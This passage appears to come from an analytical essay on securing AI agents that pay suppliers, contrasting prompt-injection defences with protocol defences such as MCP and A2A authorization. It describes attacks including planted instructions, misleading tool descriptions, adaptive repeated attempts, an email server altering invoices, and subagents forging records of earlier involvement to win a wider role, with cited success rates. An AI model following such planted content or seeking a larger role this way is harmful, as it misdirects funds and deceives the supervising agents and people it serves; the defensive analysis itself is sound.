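AuthorityFlow sets which sources may determine which facts before it checks a proposed call. It then traces each argument back to the text that supports it. The argument passes only if the text supports the value and the source has authority over that fact for the current task. For example, the company's supplier record might have authority over an account number, while the body of an email doesn't.

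This suggests a way to move some fabricated results into the group that authorization would stop. Liu, Gai and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Canary-Mas*, define authorization more broadly than a login service does:

authorized use = valid under the protocol ∧ allowed by the task,

where ∧ means "and". Under this definition, a credit bureau's remark that the timber merchant has changed banks fails the second condition, because a credit bureau has no authority over bank details. But a false credit rating from the same bureau passes, because ratings are exactly what the company hired it to supply. AuthorityFlow has the same limit, since its threat model assumes that the attacker can't alter protected authoritative records. Fabricated results therefore belong among the attacks that survive both remedies whenever the liar is the authorized source.

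The case is less clear when the email server alters an invoice before passing it to the host. The server proves its identity correctly and has permission to return mail, so authentication would expose the change only if the merchant signed its invoices and the host checked the signature. But the merchant isn't a party to MCP or A2A.

Tool descriptions can also mislead an agent without giving it instructions. *Subverting Tool Arguments* (2026) presents GRAFT, an attack that changes a tool's stated purpose. The agent then supplies the attacker's chosen value only while doing what the user asked, so MELON's second run would have little to detect. The attack is closer to a false statement than to a planted instruction, because a model has to accept some account of a tool's purpose before it can use the tool.

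A remote agent's questions are harder to classify. A2A lets agents ask for more information, so a client that treated every question as an attack couldn't use the protocol properly. The extra "requirements" that led Unit 42's financial assistant to buy shares were planted instructions, which an ideal model would ignore. But if a credit agent with a valid login asks how large a planned payment is, there is no planted instruction for the model to recognize, and the danger is in what the credit agent does with the answer.

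The classification of the Azure DevOps attack depends on how narrowly one defines "perfect" authorization. It belongs with the planted-instruction attacks because the assistant stayed within the reviewer's permissions, but a token restricted to one project would have limited the damage.

### When the attacker is a participant

Unlike a stranger who sends one email, a tool server or remote agent receives replies, can change its approach after a failed attack, and has a legitimate reason to interact again later.

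Injection tests often allow for some of this. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 describes the company's adaptive tests as deliberately generous to the attacker, who can optimize against the exact scenarios and make many attempts. Anthropic argues that real attackers usually lack both advantages, since they don't know the target's setup and each attempt risks detection. This seems right for the stranger, but it is much less convincing for the credit bureau's agent, which learns about the furniture maker's setup from ordinary requests.

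Being able to make many attempts can help an attacker a great deal. In *LLMail-Inject* (2025), a public contest for adaptive attackers, teams that eventually beat a text classifier made an average of 89 submissions first, and teams that beat a language model acting as judge made an average of 506, though the number varied enormously between teams. Five hundred emails from a stranger would probably attract attention at the furniture maker, but a busy remote agent could send that many messages in the course of normal work.

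A participant may also want something that ordinary injection benchmarks don't measure, such as a larger role. *The Show-Up Attack* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tests subagents that try to get a supervising agent to involve them in tasks outside their job. For example, a payment agent might persuade the supervisor to consult it before sending ordinary messages. The subagent attacks during one task, and the researchers then check whether the supervisor involves it in later, unrelated tasks.

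When Gemini 3.6 Flash played every agent, unsupported claims to a wider role worked in 16% of the later tasks, and forged records of earlier involvement worked in 99%. When GPT-5.6 Sol played every agent, the rates were 83% and 85%. Gemini still completed 94% of tasks under the forged-records attack, so its users would have had little reason to suspect anything. An authorization rule that fixed which agents may take part in which tasks would prevent this show-up attack.

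Returning also helps an attacker because some systems keep a memory. Zhang and colleagues distinguish between retrying an attack from a fresh start and exposing the same system to it repeatedly. They found that repeated exposure raised the success rate, and that the effect could persist after the attacks stopped.

Being a participant also has disadvantages for the attacker, who has an identity, perhaps a contract, and a record of past messages. Liu and colleagues tested attackers who were ordinary participants with valid credentials, using 975 pairs of tasks that differed only in whether one participant misbehaved. The first step of the attack often worked at least 90% of the time, but the rate at which this led to actual harm ranged from 7.1% to 100%. A later agent can still stop the attack, for instance by checking that a payment has approval before submitting it. Evidence that traced messages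 from agent to agent raised investigators' score for identifying the responsible agent from 29.7% to 95.5%.

### What repeated exposure does to a small risk

Suppose that a hostile remote agent has a 1% chance of success each time the assistant reads one of its reports. If the exposures are independent, the chance of at least one success in 100 exposures is

1 − (1 − 0.01)^100 = 1 − 0.366 ≈ 63%.

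For a furniture maker that checks one new supplier a week, 100 exposures take about two years. A stranger who sends the company one email still has only the original 1% chance of success. The stranger can make up for this by writing to more companies. Anthropic points out that the same email can go to a thousand inboxes, which at 1% each would produce ten successes on average. Both approaches work well for the criminal, but they pose very different risks to any one company.

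Assuming independence overstates the risk if some setups are much more vulnerable than others, as the results for Claude Opus 4.5 suggested. If one company in ten has a setup that fails 10% of the time and the other nine have setups that never fail, the average failure rate is still 1% per exposure. But after 100 exposures at each company, the attacker has succeeded at only about 10% of them, not 63%.

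Anthropic's coding tests for Fable 5.1 show that vulnerability varies between scenarios. With the company's injection detectors on, 2.05% of attempts succeeded. If every scenario had been equally vulnerable, 200 attempts at each would have produced at least one success in about 98% of them. In fact, 18 of the 40 scenarios (45%) had at least one. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) accounts for this kind of variation by letting the chance of success differ between harmful requests instead of assuming one shared rate.

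Repeating the same text also helps an attacker less than trying something new. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026), a study of repeated jailbreak attempts, warns that a success rate over N attempts means little unless the attempts differ. In one of its tests, a hundred attempts used the same text on a model with randomness switched off, so they were hardly separate attempts. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026) measured the difference on a very small open model. The best kind of attack it tested worked about half the time, so ten independent attempts would succeed at least once in 99.9% of cases. Resending one prompt ten times succeeded at least once in 93.6% of cases.

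The formula can also understate the risk when the attacker is a participant. Suppose the hostile agent learns from its failures, and its chance of success rises by a tenth of a percentage point with each exposure, from 1% on the first to 10.9% on the hundredth. The chance of at least one success is then 99.8%. A memory that keeps the attacker's false statements could have a similar effect even if the attacker learned nothing.

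Detection, by contrast, lowers the attacker's chances considerably. Suppose each exposure still has a 1% chance of success, but each failed attempt has a 5% chance of getting the agent removed. Each exposure then leads to removal 4.95% of the time, so the attacker eventually wins with probability 1 / (1 + 4.95), or about 17%. Without detection, a model that was twice as resistant would reduce the 63% only to 39%. For a company that deals with the same agents for years, noticing failed attacks could help more than a moderately better model.

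### One fraudulent payment under both threat models

Suppose that the operator of the furniture maker's email server is the thief.

1. The timber merchant emails a genuine invoice for the €4,000 deposit. The server's operator replaces the account number before returning the message to the host.
2. The credit bureau's agent honestly reports that the merchant is in good financial health.
3. The model writes a payment call with the thief's account number. The clerk sees the right merchant and amount, and approves it.
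4. The payments firm receives a valid call with a valid token and sends the money.

A reviewer who starts from injection research assumes that the attacker is a stranger and that the email tool can be trusted. They would recommend a model trained to resist planted instructions, a filter on incoming mail, a CaMeL-style separation between planning and reading, and approval by the clerk. These measures are sensible against a malicious email, but the altered invoice contains no instruction for them to catch. Because the reviewer trusts the tool, they also have no reason to ask whether the server returned what the merchant sent.

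A reviewer who starts from the protocols suspects the email server, and would recommend pinning the tool definition, verifying the server's identity, limiting each token to one server, giving access to as little of the mailbox as possible, and signing the payment call. These measures wouldn't stop the payment either. The company approved the server, the server's description hasn't changed, and it has permission to read the mail. The host signs a call that already contains the wrong number. The second reviewer is still better placed than the first, because someone who suspects the server may think to check its results elsewhere.

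The thief's number could have entered the payment in several other ways.

| How the thief's account number gets in | Injection defences | Protocol defences |
|---|---|---|
| A stranger's email tells the assistant to use a new account | Often stop it | Miss it |
| A stranger sends a fake invoice with no instruction | Mostly miss it | Miss it |
| The email server alters the real invoice | Miss it | Miss it, unless the merchant signs invoices |
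| The credit agent reports a change of bank | Stop it if the plan takes the number only from the invoice | Miss it |
| A gateway rewrites the call after the clerk approves it | Miss it | Stop it if the host signs the call and the payments firm checks |
| A thief pays directly with a stolen token | Miss it | Stop it if the token works only with the host's key |

The defenses in neither column are enough to protect the company on their own, and the fake invoice and the altered one get past most of the defenses in both. A rule like AuthorityFlow's, under which only the company's own supplier record may set an account number, would catch both invoices if the supplier already had a record. The timber merchant doesn't have one yet, so the clerk would still have to phone to check the account number.

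### One threat model or two

This payment supports the case for a single threat model. If one team secures the model and another secures the connections, both can do their jobs correctly and the company still loses €4,000. *AutoDojo* places the trust boundary between the agent and the data it reads, so the company has one place to check, however the data arrived. Liu and colleagues define authorization with one rule that combines the two kinds of check. They built a guard on similar principles and tested it on finance tasks, where it cut the attack's first-step success rate from 86.1% to 53.8% and the rate of harmful consequences from 65.5% to 31.2%. The guard also prevented some tasks from being completed, and the remaining rates are too high for anything that moves money.

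The main reason to separate the two kinds of threat model is that different people have to fix the problems. Lotfi and colleagues point out that testing particular products can't reveal a gap in the specification that every compliant product inherits. A2A's committee can decide who owns a conversation without waiting for better models, but it can't write a rule that makes a model resist persuasive text. Maloyan and Namiot also distinguish weaknesses in the protocol from bugs in particular servers, which vendors can patch. They accept that hosts could label server-written prompts without any change to MCP, but reply that the specification doesn't require hosts to do so.

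Even a model that ignored every planted instruction would not fix the flaws in tokens, identities and conversation ownership, so protocol designers don't need to settle whether prompt injection can be solved. The answer does partly determine how much they should rely on better models, but it is disputed. According to Schneier on Security, preventing prompt injection is impossible in the general case, though developers are getting much better at blocking it in specific ones. A reader replied that the paper behind this claim was about jailbreaks, and that models built differently might keep instructions and data apart.

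A company is better off with one threat model that covers both the model and the protocol, because it loses the same money whichever route the thief takes. Researchers who report flaws should keep the two kinds separate, because a model developer can act only on flaws in the model and a standards committee only on flaws in the protocol. Lies from an authorized source, such as a credit bureau, don't fit either arrangement well. No change to the model or the protocol would make the bureau honest, so the company that chose it has to check its work.
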